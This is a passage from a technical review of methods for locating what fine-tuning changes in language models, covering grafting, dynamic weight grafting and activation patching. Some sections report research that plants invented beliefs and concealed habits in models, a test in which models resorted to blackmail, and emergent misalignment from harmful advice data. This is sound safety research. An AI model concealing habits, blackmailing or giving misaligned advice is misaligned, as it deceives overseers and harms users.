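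The transfer raised average accuracy on science questions in nine languages from 12.3% to 16.0%. The general model scored 25.5%, so the transfer recovered 28% of the lost accuracy. It changed less than 5% of the parameters and reduced mathematics accuracy only from 88.2% to 87.4%. Three other merging methods reached 13.0% to 13.4% on science. A larger transfer followed by a short round of further training raised science accuracy to 19.2% but lowered mathematics accuracy to 85.0%. The same training without any transfer reached 16.7% on science.

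The transfer probably did not recover scientific knowledge. The questions come from GPQA, a four-option multiple-choice test, so guessing should score about 25%. The general model scored barely above that, and the mathematics model scored far below it. A model can do worse than guessing if it often fails to give a usable answer, so the transfer may have mostly restored the ability to answer in the right form and language.

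The selected channels also depended more on language than on subject. English mathematics shared 68% of its channels with English science but only 25% with Arabic mathematics. In models based on Llama 2, the channels for English mathematics, science and programming overlapped by 82% to 89%. Jin and colleagues merged three of these models, and their method scored 41.8 on average, against 41.6 for simply adding the updates. But they selected 90% of the channels for each ability to get that result, so the method barely localized the abilities.

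Their most useful finding about location is that large activation differences and large weight changes mostly occur in different places. For mathematics and science in English and Arabic, only 3.8% to 5.6% of the top channels by activation difference were also in the top 1% by weight change, compared with 1% expected by chance. Across all eleven languages, the overlap ranged from 2.7% to 21.7%. A channel's activation can change because its own weights changed or because its input did, as with the relay in the toy model. If many of the selected channels mainly pass on changes from elsewhere, copying their rows would miss much of the cause, which may partly explain why the recovery was so incomplete.

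### Moving a block of layers into another model

Lee and colleagues also used activations to choose what to move, but they looked at how each layer relates to the others. They borrowed the method from neuroscience, where researchers measure how similarly brain regions behave and arrange them along a line, with similar regions close together.

They studied six pairs of models, each made up of a base model and a version trained to reason. Three pairs were Ministral models, two were Qwen and one was Llama. They ran both models of a pair on the same 87 mathematics problems and recorded activations at 11 points in every layer. Next they computed how similar the recordings were for every pair of points. The similarity is high when tokens with similar activations at one point also have similar activations at the other. From these similarities they derived one coordinate per point, aligned the coordinates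 of the two models, and averaged them within each layer:

shift of a layer = |coordinate in reasoning model − coordinate in base model|

They smoothed the shifts over three neighbouring layers, then took the longest unbroken run of layers whose shift was at least 70% of the maximum. For Llama this rule selected 15 of the 32 layers, so they raised the threshold to 85%, which left eight.

Grafting these layers into the matching instruction-tuned models produced the average gains given earlier, of 3.2 to 5.1 points, on the 87 problems and on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. All three 95% confidence intervals exclude zero, but they reflect only the variation between repeated attempts at the same problems. The results varied a lot between models. The smallest Ministral model went from 13.1% to 25.0% on AIME 2025, while on AIME 2024 Llama lost 1.9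 points and the largest Ministral lost 0.6.

Overall accuracy can rise even if a model starts failing some problems it used to solve, so they also tracked individual problems. After the graft, the models still solved 91.9% of the problems they had solved before, compared with 82.2% after grafts of the same width that didn't overlap the chosen layers. The models also solved 18.1% of the problems they had previously failed, compared with 10.0% after the non-overlapping grafts.

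To test whether the position mattered, they moved a block of the same width along each model, two layers at a time. The chosen block beat the average of the other positions in all 18 combinations of model and test. This is a fairly easy comparison, because replacing the first or last layers of a model can do a lot of damage whatever the new layers contain. A block from the middle of the model is a harder comparison. The chosen block differed from the middle block in 15 cases. It did better in 13 of them, and its average advantage over all 15 was 6.8 points, so the method does more than avoid the first and last layers.

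The grafts transferred only a small part of the reasoning models' advantage, as a separate test on 413 other problems shows:

| Accuracy on 413 other problems | Instruction-tuned | With grafted layers | Reasoning-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 85.5 | 88.6 | 87.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 83.5 | 85.5 | 93.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 89.6 | 90.3 | 86.2 |
| Llama 8B | 50.1 | 53.8 | 86.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 80.4 | 82.6 | 93.7 |
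| Ministral 14B | 92.0 | 91.0 | 90.6 |

The reasoning model had a large lead in the two Qwen pairs and in Llama, and the graft closed 21% of the gap in the smaller Qwen model, 17% in the larger one and 10% in Llama. Two of the grafted Ministral models did better than both of their source models. On AIME, all three grafted Ministral models also solved some problems that neither source model had solved. The effect of a graft therefore seems to depend on how the new layers work with the old ones, which is evidence against the idea that a graft transfers a stored skill intact.

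The grafted models wrote longer answers, which might explain their improvement. To test this, Lee and colleagues added the word "Wait" whenever any of five ungrafted models stopped early, to make it continue. This sometimes helped, but it did not consistently match the results of grafting.

The location found depends on the search method. Choosing the layers with AIME problems instead of the 87 easier ones produced blocks that beat randomly placed blocks in only three of six models on AIME 2024 and one of six on AIME 2025. Measuring the shift from the instruction-tuned model instead of the base model selected entirely different layers in all three Ministral models.

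### Whether the new host can use the part

Grafts from successive stages of training show how much the result depends on the receiving model. In OLMo 3 7B, the pattern of shifts in layers 8 to 14 was 41% complete after 2,000 steps of reasoning training and 97% complete after 12,000, and accuracy rose with it. After that, the pattern hardly changed, but accuracy on AIME rose another 13 to 18 points.

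By the end of training, layers 8 to 14 were no longer the best ones to graft onto the base model. They raised accuracy on the 87 problems by 8.0 points, while layers 22 to 28 raised it by 11.5. Shifting the second block up two layers, to layers 24 to 30, reduced accuracy by 25.7 points. Layers 24 to 30 clearly work in the fully trained model, and the versions from 8,000 steps into training had improved the base model. The later versions presumably rely on changes elsewhere that the base model lacks. A failed graft is therefore poor evidence that the grafted layers contain nothing useful.

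Lee and colleagues also swapped layers in both directions between a version of Llama 8B specialised in medicine and the instruction-tuned model it came from. Copying layers 13 to 18 of the medical model into the instruction-tuned model raised accuracy on medical exam questions from 63.2% to 69.6%, about two thirds of the way to the medical model's 73.0%. When they put the original layers back into the medical model, its accuracy was 73.8%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. So these layers are enough for much of the improvement but not necessary for it, which suggests that the rest of the medical model can compensate when they are replaced.

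### Adding a whole update to a later model

Researchers can also move an entire update without choosing a region. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* to give models unusual beliefs and habits for safety research. A common method is to fine-tune a finished model on synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and company reports, in which the belief is true, but this can damage other beliefs. Training the base model on the documents avoids much of this damage, but requires repeating all the later training that turns it into an assistant.

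Their shortcut is to fine-tune the base model and add the resulting update to the finished assistant:

θ(result) = θ(assistant) + update learned on the base model

They also call this grafting, but unlike Panigrahi and colleagues' grafting, it applies the whole update, and to a different model from the one the update was trained on.

In Qwen3 14B, the transferred update produced as firm a belief in the documents' invented entities as direct fine-tuning did, and damaged other beliefs less. The original model gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film *Blade Runner*, a 3% chance of being real. This rose to 18% with the transferred update and 53% after direct fine-tuning.

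Nutter and colleagues trained updates to OLMo 3 32B at several stages, from just before instruction tuning to the finished assistant, and applied each update to every checkpoint of its branch. The update trained before instruction tuning left the model's preferences about as consistent as they had been at every later stage, while the other updates made them less consistent wherever they were applied. The loss of consistency therefore depended mainly on which checkpoint the update was trained on, and much less on which later checkpoint received it.

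Transferred updates did not always change behaviour as easily as belief. In Llama 3.3 70B, the transferred update again produced strong belief in the invented entities. But it raised the score for how clearly the model showed the intended habits only from 27 to 43 on a scale from 0 to 100, while direct fine-tuning raised it to 75. Further training to conceal the habits almost closed this gap.

The results depended most on the host model when the training data was conversational. Nutter and colleagues used examples of bad medical or financial advice, which can also make a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Direct fine-tuning produced misaligned answers to 15% of test questions with the medical data and 17% with the financial data. The transferred updates produced almost no misaligned answers until they were scaled up. Multiplying the medical update by 3 raised the rate to 15.8%, and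 multiplying the financial update by 2.5 raised it to 12.2%.

The transferred updates must therefore have contained what was needed, although they seemed to do nothing at normal strength. The earlier example with a and b shows how this can happen. If an update adds 1 to a, the multiplier changes by b. If later training has reduced b from 1 to a third, the same update has a third of the effect, and tripling the update restores the original effect. Real models are far more complicated, but Nutter and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the update was learned on one set of weights and used on another.

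Adding an update after instruction tuning can also have a different effect from training in the normal order. Researchers tested this with a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model that another group had trained, before instruction tuning, on documents about good values. After instruction tuning, the model resorted to blackmail 31.5% of the time in a test, against 37% for a control model trained without those documents. When the researchers instead added the update from the documents to the instruction-tuned control model, the rate was 1.2%. Instruction tuning had evidently undone most of the benefit, and adding the update afterwards avoided that loss. Using the transferred update to predict the documents' effect in normal training would therefore have greatly overestimated it.

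These experiments show that an update can work in a model it was not trained on, but they provide little evidence about where in the update the skill is stored. In the toy model, for example, adding the whole update to another version of the model would produce the behaviour without showing whether a, b or c was responsible. To find out, one would have to transfer parts of the update separately, preferably to several host models, because a part that fails in one may work in another.

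## Swapping in fine-tuned weights at single word positions

A transformer processes every word of a prompt with the same weights, so a graft normally applies to the whole text. It can show that certain parameters hold a new fact, but not where in the text the model uses them. Suppose fine-tuning has taught a model that two actors starred in a film together. The model might add the co-star to its representation of the first actor while processing that actor's name, or it might retrieve the co-star only when predicting the next word. In *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction*, Nief, Richardson and colleagues (2025) distinguished between these possibilities by using fine-tuned weights at some words and pre-trained weights at the others, a method they call dynamic weight grafting.

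### How the swap works

The mask now has an entry for every component c at every token position t:

weights of c at position t = fine-tuned if m(c, t) = 1, pre-trained if m(c, t) = 0

A component can be a whole layer or a single matrix. If each component's entries are the same at every position, this is ordinary grafting.

One of the training facts was that Kathryn Harrold and Uta Hagen starred in *Temporary Afternoon: Purple*, an invented horror film. The test prompt is "Kathryn Harrold starred in a movie with", and the right next word is "Uta". To use fine-tuned weights only at the last word, the experimenter first runs the pre-trained model on everything up to "movie", one token at a time. At each position, the model stores the keys and values that later positions use for attention. The experimenter then swaps in all the fine-tuned weights and runs the model on "with" to get probabilities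 for the next token. In this last step, the attention heads compute their queries with fine-tuned weights but apply them to the stored keys and values, which came from the pre-trained weights.

In this run, the fine-tuned weights never process the name "Kathryn Harrold". If the model still predicts "Uta", the fact must have come from the weights used at "with". In the opposite experiment, only the name is processed with fine-tuned weights, and the fact has to reach the last word through the stored keys and values.

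Activation patching can't separate the two cases as easily, because a patched vector may only pass on what earlier components supplied, as with the relay in the toy model. A weight swap keeps the incoming vector and changes only what the component does with it.

Nief and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 1.2 to 2.8 billion parameters (GPT-2 XL, Pythia 2.8B, Gemma 1.1 2B and Llama 3.2 1B). They made three datasets, each with 1,000 sets of film details written into ten templates, some like short news articles and some like questions with answers. One dataset had real actors in invented films, and another had invented actors in invented films. The third had real actors shuffled among real films, so that Keanu Reeves might star in *The Departed* alongside Meryl Streep. The pattern was similar in all three, even though the shuffled facts sometimes contradicted what the model had learned before.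 The figures below are for real actors in invented films.

An answer counted as correct if the first token of the co-star's name was among the five most probable next tokens. Nief and colleagues chose this lenient measure because the prompt has other reasonable continuations, such as "a" or the title of a film, and because a model can split a name into tokens in several ways.

### Enrichment and recall

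| Words processed with fine-tuned weights | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|
| First actor's name | 28% in GPT-2 XL, the model where this worked best |
| Last word | 53% in Gemma; much weaker in GPT-2 XL and Pythia |
| Name and last word | Close to full fine-tuning in all four models |
| Everything except the name and last word | Near zero in all four models |
| Everything except the name | Better than the last word alone, except in Gemma |
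| Everything except the last word | Near zero, except in GPT-2 XL |

For comparison, the fully fine-tuned Gemma scored 100%. The results suggest that a model can produce a new fact in two ways. In enrichment, the fine-tuned weights add the fact to the vectors at the actor's name, and attention carries it to the last word. In recall, the pre-trained weights process the name, and the fine-tuned weights at the last word produce the fact from it.

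The evidence is better for recall than for enrichment. Gemma got more than half the answers right without any fine-tuned weights at the name. Enrichment alone helped much less, and in three of the models, fine-tuned weights at all the earlier words had almost no effect when the last word used pre-trained weights. By the standards used for other grafts, fine-tuned weights are close to necessary at the last word in those three models, but not necessary at the name in Gemma. Full performance depended on both enrichment and recall.

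The words between the name and the last word also matter in some models. GPT-2 XL did fairly well with pre-trained weights at the last word, as long as all the earlier words had fine-tuned ones. Nief and colleagues suggest that the model can extract the fact from the enriched name at words such as "starred" and pass it on, but they didn't test this. In Pythia and GPT-2 XL, when the name had no fine-tuned weights, adding them at the middle words greatly improved recall at the last word. Recall may therefore be spread over several words in these models.

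The last word of this prompt is a preposition that belongs to the verb, so the word itself could have mattered rather than its position. A second prompt separated the two: "Q: Who starred in a movie alongside Brad Pitt? A: An actor named". The last word again mattered most, although "named" belongs to neither the verb nor its preposition. Another version added the film's title. Fine-tuned weights at the title alone weren't enough to produce the co-star, but in all four models they helped when the last word had fine-tuned weights too.

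The top-5 measure can count an answer as correct even when the model gives it very little probability. With fine-tuned weights only at the last word, Gemma gave "John" a probability of 90.1% in a case where the answer was "Uta". "Uta" came fifth with 0.8%, so the answer counted as correct. In five randomly chosen cases, four counted as correct, but only one had the right name in first place. Some unusual names, such as "Tyne" and "Hilary", appeared in more than one of the five lists, so the weights at the last word may partly work by making a set of names from the training data more likely. That can't be the whole explanation, because any five names would cover far less than 53% of the actors in the dataset.

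The failures of enrichment may have a similar cause. In one typical case, with fine-tuned weights only at the name, Gemma gave a probability of 36.5% to "a", 15.1% to "an" and 9.1% to "the", followed by 1.6% to the right answer, "Robert". The fact had reached the last word, but the pre-trained weights there mostly predicted a phrase like "a friend". Some of the benefit of adding fine-tuned weights at the last word probably comes from learning that a name should follow, which is part of the task and not specific to this fact.

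Nief and colleagues chose the positions in advance, so the objection that a mask search may itself learn the task doesn't apply. But grafting at a position doesn't show where in the parameters the fact is stored. A graft at the last word uses every fine-tuned weight in the model, and the same weights would also be available at the name. Finding which weights hold the fact requires swapping components separately.

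### Which components recall the fact

Fine-tuning on film facts also teaches a model the sentence format and that an actor's name comes next. To separate this knowledge of the task from the facts themselves, Nief and colleagues used the reversal curse, the finding that a model trained on "A starred in a movie with B" usually can't complete "B starred in a movie with". They trained a task model on each pair of actors in one order only and a relation model on both orders, then tested the order missing from the task model's training data. The task model had learned the format and the names, but it couldn't give the answer.

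They then swapped parts of the relation model into the task model at the last word. Swapping the MLP layers and just the attention heads' output matrices did nearly as well as swapping the MLP layers and all of the attention components. In Gemma and Llama, swapping the output matrices and MLP layers in the last quarter of the model was enough to recover most of the fine-tuned performance. Leaving out the output matrices reduced top-5 accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama. GPT-2 XL and Pythia showed much weaker recall, so there was less of it to trace.

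In a further experiment, they modified the pre-trained model at the last word, giving it the task model's attention and, in the upper half of the network, the relation model's output matrices and MLP layers. This hybrid worked much better when it also used the task model's attention at the actor's name. Recall therefore seems to depend on some processing at the name, even if that processing doesn't supply the answer. One plausible account is that attention at the name puts it into a form that the last word can use, attention at the last word fetches it, and the late output matrices and MLP layers turn it into the co-star's name. *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, the version published at the ICLR conference in 2026, similarly describes recall as attention learned for the task plus an entity-specific step in the final MLP layers.

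This also means that position grafting may underestimate what the weights at the last word contain. If those weights need the name in a form that the pre-trained weights don't produce, recall will fail even when they store the fact. On the other hand, the task model was trained on every pair in the opposite order, so its weights may hold some trace of the pairing that doesn't show up in its answers. A task model trained on completely different actors would be a cleaner control.

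### Why knocking out attention gives a different answer

The idea of enrichment comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied facts that GPT-2 XL and GPT-J (6 billion parameters) learned in pre-training. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it already completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which should lead to "Apple".

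Their main method was attention knockout. At a chosen layer, they set the attention scores from the last position to the subject to minus infinity, so the last position received no information from the subject there. Information could still have reached the last position at an earlier layer, so they blocked several neighbouring layers at a time, nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect at earlier layers.

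They also looked at what information the model adds to the subject's vector. They converted the vector at the subject's last token into a ranking of words, as if it were the model's final output, and counted how many of the top 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose to almost half in the upper layers. Setting the output of the early MLP layers to zero at that position, ten layers at a time, reduced the share by about 88%. Doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%.

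More recent work on activations is also consistent with information moving from the subject to the last word. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) patched vectors between prompts that asked for the same relation but about different entities. Patching at the entity's token changed which entity the model answered about in 90% to 100% of cases in early and middle layers, but in only 2% to 4% in late layers. Patching at the final token almost never worked until the late layers, where it succeeded in 88% to 97% of cases. But we would expect this on either route, because the actor's name has to move to the last word in recall too. The result therefore doesn't show whether the fact moved along with the entity's information.

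The two studies disagree more about the last step. Geva and colleagues separately converted each attention and MLP layer's contribution at the last position into a ranking of words, then checked whether the model's answer came first. It did for at least one attention layer in 68.2% of prompts, but for at least one MLP layer in only 31.3%. They concluded that attention heads do most of the extraction, while Nief and colleagues found an important role for the late MLP layers.

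Part of the disagreement is about what counts as attention. Geva and colleagues looked for facts in the heads' parameters by multiplying each head's value matrix by its output matrix and checking whether the product linked the subject to the answer. In GPT-2 XL, they found a head that made this link in 30.2% of the cases where attention had extracted the answer. The output matrix is also one of the two parts that mattered most in the grafting experiments. Both studies therefore place part of the last step in attention's parameters, and they differ mainly on how much the MLP layers contribute.

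Removing a component also measures everything it contributes, including abilities it had before fine-tuning, while grafting measures only the difference that fine-tuning made. Suppose the answer depends on a × b, where a is 1 if attention fetches the actor's name and b is 1 if an MLP layer links that name to the new co-star. Before fine-tuning, a is 1 and b is 0. Afterwards both are 1. Setting either one to zero in the fine-tuned model destroys the answer, so both appear essential in a knockout experiment. But grafting the fine-tuned MLP layer onto the pre-trained model produces the answer, while grafting the fine-tuned attention weights does nothing, because the pre-trained model could already fetch the name.

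Knockout can also miss components that matter, for the same reason as in the example of the two rocks. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for small sets of layers that were enough to process an entity. For example, to test whether Llama 3.1 8B could skip a layer when giving Angela Merkel's mother tongue, they replaced that layer's input with activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need that layer to process Merkel's name. For most facts, they found at least one alternative set of layers that also worked, usually deeper and longer than the one the model normally used.

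*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) describes a milder form of this redundancy, in which several independent mechanisms each add support for the right answer. That would explain why enrichment and recall can each produce some answers alone but do much better together. It also means the effect of removing one mechanism depends on how strong the others are.

The models and facts also differed. Geva and colleagues studied older models and facts from pre-training, whereas the component swaps gave clear results only in Gemma and Llama, on facts from fine-tuning. The roles of attention and MLP layers vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than MLP layers at the subject's last token, the reverse of what Geva and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL. Running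 knockout and grafting on the same fine-tuned models would show how much of the disagreement comes from the methods.

### Real articles, gentler training and two-step questions

Template sentences are much more repetitive than ordinary text, so Nief and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma on 20 Wikipedia articles about films released after the model, with five rewritten versions of each article. Using fine-tuned weights only at the name and last word again nearly matched full fine-tuning, and using them everywhere else did no better than the pre-trained model. But each route alone was weaker than it had been with the templates, and they reported top-50 accuracy alongside top-5. Twenty films is a small sample, and Gemma may have seen information about some of them before their release.

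The strength of each separate route also depends on the training. The main runs damaged some of the models' earlier abilities, so Nief and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with a tenth of the learning rate and added ordinary web text and film reviews to the training data. The overall pattern remained, but enrichment and recall each became weaker on their own. The 53% for recall in Gemma is therefore partly a result of the high learning rate and repetitive training sentences, while the finding that both positions together are enough is more robust.

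The experiments also covered very few of the possible swaps. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers, each with an attention part and an MLP part. For a prompt of seven tokens, that makes 224 separate choices between fine-tuned and pre-trained weights, or more than 10^67 combinations, even without dividing attention into its matrices. Some simple combinations work, but there may be other routes that nobody has looked for, and larger models may have different ones.

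All the test prompts asked for a single fact, and models often fail to answer questions that require combining two facts learned in fine-tuning. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, taught models facts such as which gene is expressed in an embryo and which drug targets that gene, then asked which drug targets the genes expressed in an embryo. Across six models and two subject areas, the models recalled at least 97% of the single facts but correctly answered 5% to 18% of the two-step questions.

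Dai and colleagues then copied the vectors at the entity's name from one layer of the fine-tuned model into another, without adding any outside information. With the best choice of layers, accuracy on two-step questions rose to between 18% and 54%. This is an upper bound, because they chose the layers based on the results, but it shows that the models often had information they weren't using. They argue that fine-tuning tends to store facts in very early or very late layers, while the model combines facts in the middle ones.

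Late recall would have this weakness because a model that produces the first answer only in its last few layers has few layers left to use that answer in a second step. An enriched name would make the fact available earlier, so the two routes could differ in how useful they make a new fact, even when they do equally well on single-step prompts. Nobody seems to have tested this by grafting. One could run the position swaps on two-step questions and check whether the facts that depend most on recall are the ones that fail.

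## Locating behaviour by replacing activations

Activation patching replaces a model's activations and, unlike grafting, leaves its parameters unchanged. Researchers use its best-known form, causal tracing, to locate facts that a single model learned in pre-training. They have since adapted the technique to compare a fine-tuned model with its base.

### The three runs of causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a method for finding which activations matter when a model completes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". In the clean run, the experimenter gives the model the prompt and saves every activation. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens ("Space Needle") before the first layer, so the model loses most of the information about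 which landmark the prompt names. In the restored run, the experimenter adds the same noise but overwrites the activation at one chosen layer and token with its saved clean value. The model then computes everything after that point as usual.

If the right answer comes back, the restored activation carried enough information about the subject to bring it back. The size of the effect is

tracing effect = P(answer in restored run) − P(answer in corrupted run)

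where P is a probability. Hase and colleagues divide this by the whole drop that the noise caused, which makes different facts comparable:

fractional effect = (P restored − P corrupted) / (P clean − P corrupted)

In their Space Needle example, the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 with noise. Suppose that restoring some activation raises it to 0.5. The tracing effect is then 0.499, and the fractional effect is 0.499 / 0.922, or about 0.54. A fractional effect of 0 would mean that the restoration didn't change the probability, and 1 would mean that it brought back the original probability.

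### What tracing found in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, completed correctly. They used noise three times as large as the normal spread of the token vectors and repeated each run with ten different noise samples. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%.

Restoring the residual stream had a large effect in the last few layers at the last token of the prompt and in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. The first effect is unsurprising because the prediction is computed from those activations. At the last subject token, restoring a single vector at layer 15 recovered 8.7 percentage points on average, almost half of what the noise had removed.

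To see which components were responsible, they restored the outputs of MLP layers and attention layers separately. Restoring one layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

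They also restored the stream at the last subject token while holding that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then had no effect, but restoring higher layers worked about as well as before. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead did not produce this pattern. The middle MLP layers must therefore add something at the subject that the model needs to answer.

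From this they proposed that middle MLP layers store facts about a subject and add them at the subject's last token, and that attention later copies them to the end of the prompt. Nief and colleagues call this route enrichment. The tracing results are good evidence of where the model carries the information, but weaker evidence of where the model stores it, because all three runs use the same parameters.

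Some prompts also differ from the average. When the model named the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", not the last word of the name. The model could place the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric in Tokyo without "Electric".

### How the noise, the window and the measure change the result

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the GPT-2 XL experiment but replaced the subject with a similar one instead of adding noise. For example, they replaced the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. With this one change, the clear peak in the MLP layers around layer 16 mostly disappeared. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a replaced subject.

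Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise does more than remove information, because the model never encountered such vectors in training. They found some evidence for this in GPT-2 small, using sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the next word should be "Mary". Certain attention heads copy the name, and on clean prompts they give "Mary" 58% of their attention. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads still worked normally and attended to "John" instead. When they added noise, the heads split their attention, with 26% on one name and 21% on the other, so the noise had disturbed the mechanism they were trying to trace. Noise doesn't always exaggerate the peak, though. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, replacing words gave a sharper one.

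In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that restoring a window of MLP layers together also gave a higher peak effect than adding up the effects of restoring each layer alone. The peak was 1.40 times as high for a window of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. The layers may do something together that none does alone, or the window may block corrupted information that would otherwise enter between restored layers. Either way, the result describes the whole window, so a peak "at layer 17" with a ten-layer window means somewhere between layers 13 and 22.

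The choice of measure matters because components add to the scores, called logits, that a model gives each possible next word, not to the probabilities it calculates from them. Adding 2 to the right answer's score raises its probability from 50% to 88%, but from 0.1% to only 0.7%. In the Space Needle example, a component that only added 2 to this score would have a fractional effect below 0.01. On the scale of log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), the noised run is at −6.91 and the clean run is at 2.48, so the same component would close 21% of the gap. Restoring the probability to 0.5 would have a fractional effect of 0.74 on this scale, instead of 0.54.

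The method of corrupting the subject and the measure of the effect both change how important the last subject token seems. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the subject, the total effect at the last subject token was 4.3 times that at the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.2 times when measured by the difference between the scores of the right and wrong answers. When they used noise instead, the ratios were 1.7 and 0.8, so the measure determined which tokens seemed more important. They recommend replacing words and using score differences.

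The choice of replacement activations also determines which components the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that switching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" reveals components that handle the landmark, while switching between English and Italian versions of the first prompt reveals those that handle the language. Neither switch would reveal a component that behaves the same way in both runs, even if the model couldn't answer without it.

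### Copying activations from a fine-tuned model

To study fine-tuning, one can take the two runs from two models instead of two prompts. Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, called this cross-model activation patching. The base model and the fine-tuned model process the same input, and the experimenter copies the output of some component from the second into the first:

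effect = score(base model with the fine-tuned activation) − score(base model)

Copying activations between the original and fine-tuned models doesn't require the experimenter to choose any noise, and any difference between the two models' activations must come from the parameter update. But a difference in the copied component's output can come from any part of the update that acts earlier in the run, including parts outside that component.

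Prakash and colleagues applied this to entity tracking, the ability to keep track of which thing is where. A typical prompt lists the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q") and ends with "Box F contains the". They compared Llama-7B with three models fine-tuned from it: Vicuna on conversations, and Goat and FLoat on arithmetic. Goat's training used LoRA, while FLoat's changed the original weights. Oddly, the arithmetic training improved entity tracking from 66% to 82%.

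They first used path patching to find the attention heads that Llama-7B uses. This method replaces only what one component passes to another, without changing its other connections. After they removed heads that contributed little, the circuit had 72 heads in four groups. At the last token, 40 heads attend to the right object and copy it as the answer. Seven other heads at the last token determine where those 40 attend, using information that 20 heads gather at the box label in the question. Five more heads collect information at an earlier mention of the label.

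This chain mostly passes along the object's position in the list. When Prakash and colleagues copied the outputs of the middle groups from a prompt about the third box into a run on another prompt, the model tended to name the third object in that other prompt's list. The same heads had the same function in the fine-tuned models.

To test the circuit alone, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average and kept all the MLP layers:

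| Accuracy | Full model | Llama's 72 heads alone |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | 82% | 72% |

The circuit keeps at least 88% of each model's accuracy, while random circuits of the same size score about zero. This is good evidence that the base model's mechanism survives fine-tuning. The circuit explains the improvement less well, since Goat keeps only 7 of the 16 points it gained over Llama when it is limited to the circuit's heads.

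When they searched for circuits in Goat and FLoat directly, they found 175 heads in each. They describe these as roughly containing the original circuit, though when the heads are compared group by group, Goat's has only 54 of the original 72. They also concluded that fine-tuning had added components. One of their results suggests another explanation for part of the gain. In Llama-7B, with no fine-tuned values, Goat's circuit alone scored 77%, 11 points better than the full model. Many of the extra heads were apparently useful before fine-tuning, and some of the heads outside the circuit were interfering. Fine-tuning may have helped partly by reducing that interference. But as with the mask searches on RoBERTa, choosing which heads to keep can itself improve performance on a task.

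In the cross-model patches, replacing the outputs of Llama-7B's object-fetching heads with those from Goat or FLoat was enough to match the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Doing the same for the heads that pass on the position also improved accuracy considerably. Activations from the fine-tuned models therefore still work in Llama-7B, and the improvement is already present in the output of the object-fetching heads.

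Fine-tuning may not have improved the heads themselves. They may be passing on changes from earlier layers, like the relay in the toy model. The gain from the position-passing heads suggests that some of the improvement arises earlier. Finding out whether the heads themselves improved would require copying their weights instead of their outputs.

### Shared heads in emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it behave badly across a much wider range of topics. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, investigated whether different harmful datasets act through the same attention heads. They trained three LoRA versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous extreme-sports recommendations. On unrelated prompts, 27%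 to 35% of the models' answers were misaligned.

A single next word isn't enough to tell whether an answer is misaligned, so they compared activations instead. They gave each model 50 prompts, each with an acceptable answer and a misaligned one, and subtracted the average activations for the acceptable answers from those for the misaligned ones to get a direction in the residual stream. They then copied one head's output at a time from the fine-tuned model into the base model and measured how far this turned the stream at layer 23 towards that direction. They used this measure to rank 368 heads for each model.

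| Model | Top five heads (layer.head) |
|---|---|
| Medical | **21.4**, **21.1**, 20.8, 17.3, **18.3** |
| Financial | **21.1**, **21.4**, 19.13, **18.3**, 22.3 |
| Sports | **21.1**, **21.4**, **18.3**, 18.0, 21.3 |

The three heads in bold appear in all three lists. This is very unlikely to be chance. Even if the lists could only include the 96 heads in layers 17 to 22, three random lists of five would share about 0.01 heads on average.

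Haseeb and Tahir next tested whether the heads affect what the models write. As each model generated its answers, they replaced the outputs of its top five heads with those of the base model:

| Misaligned answers | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Top five heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Random heads replaced | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

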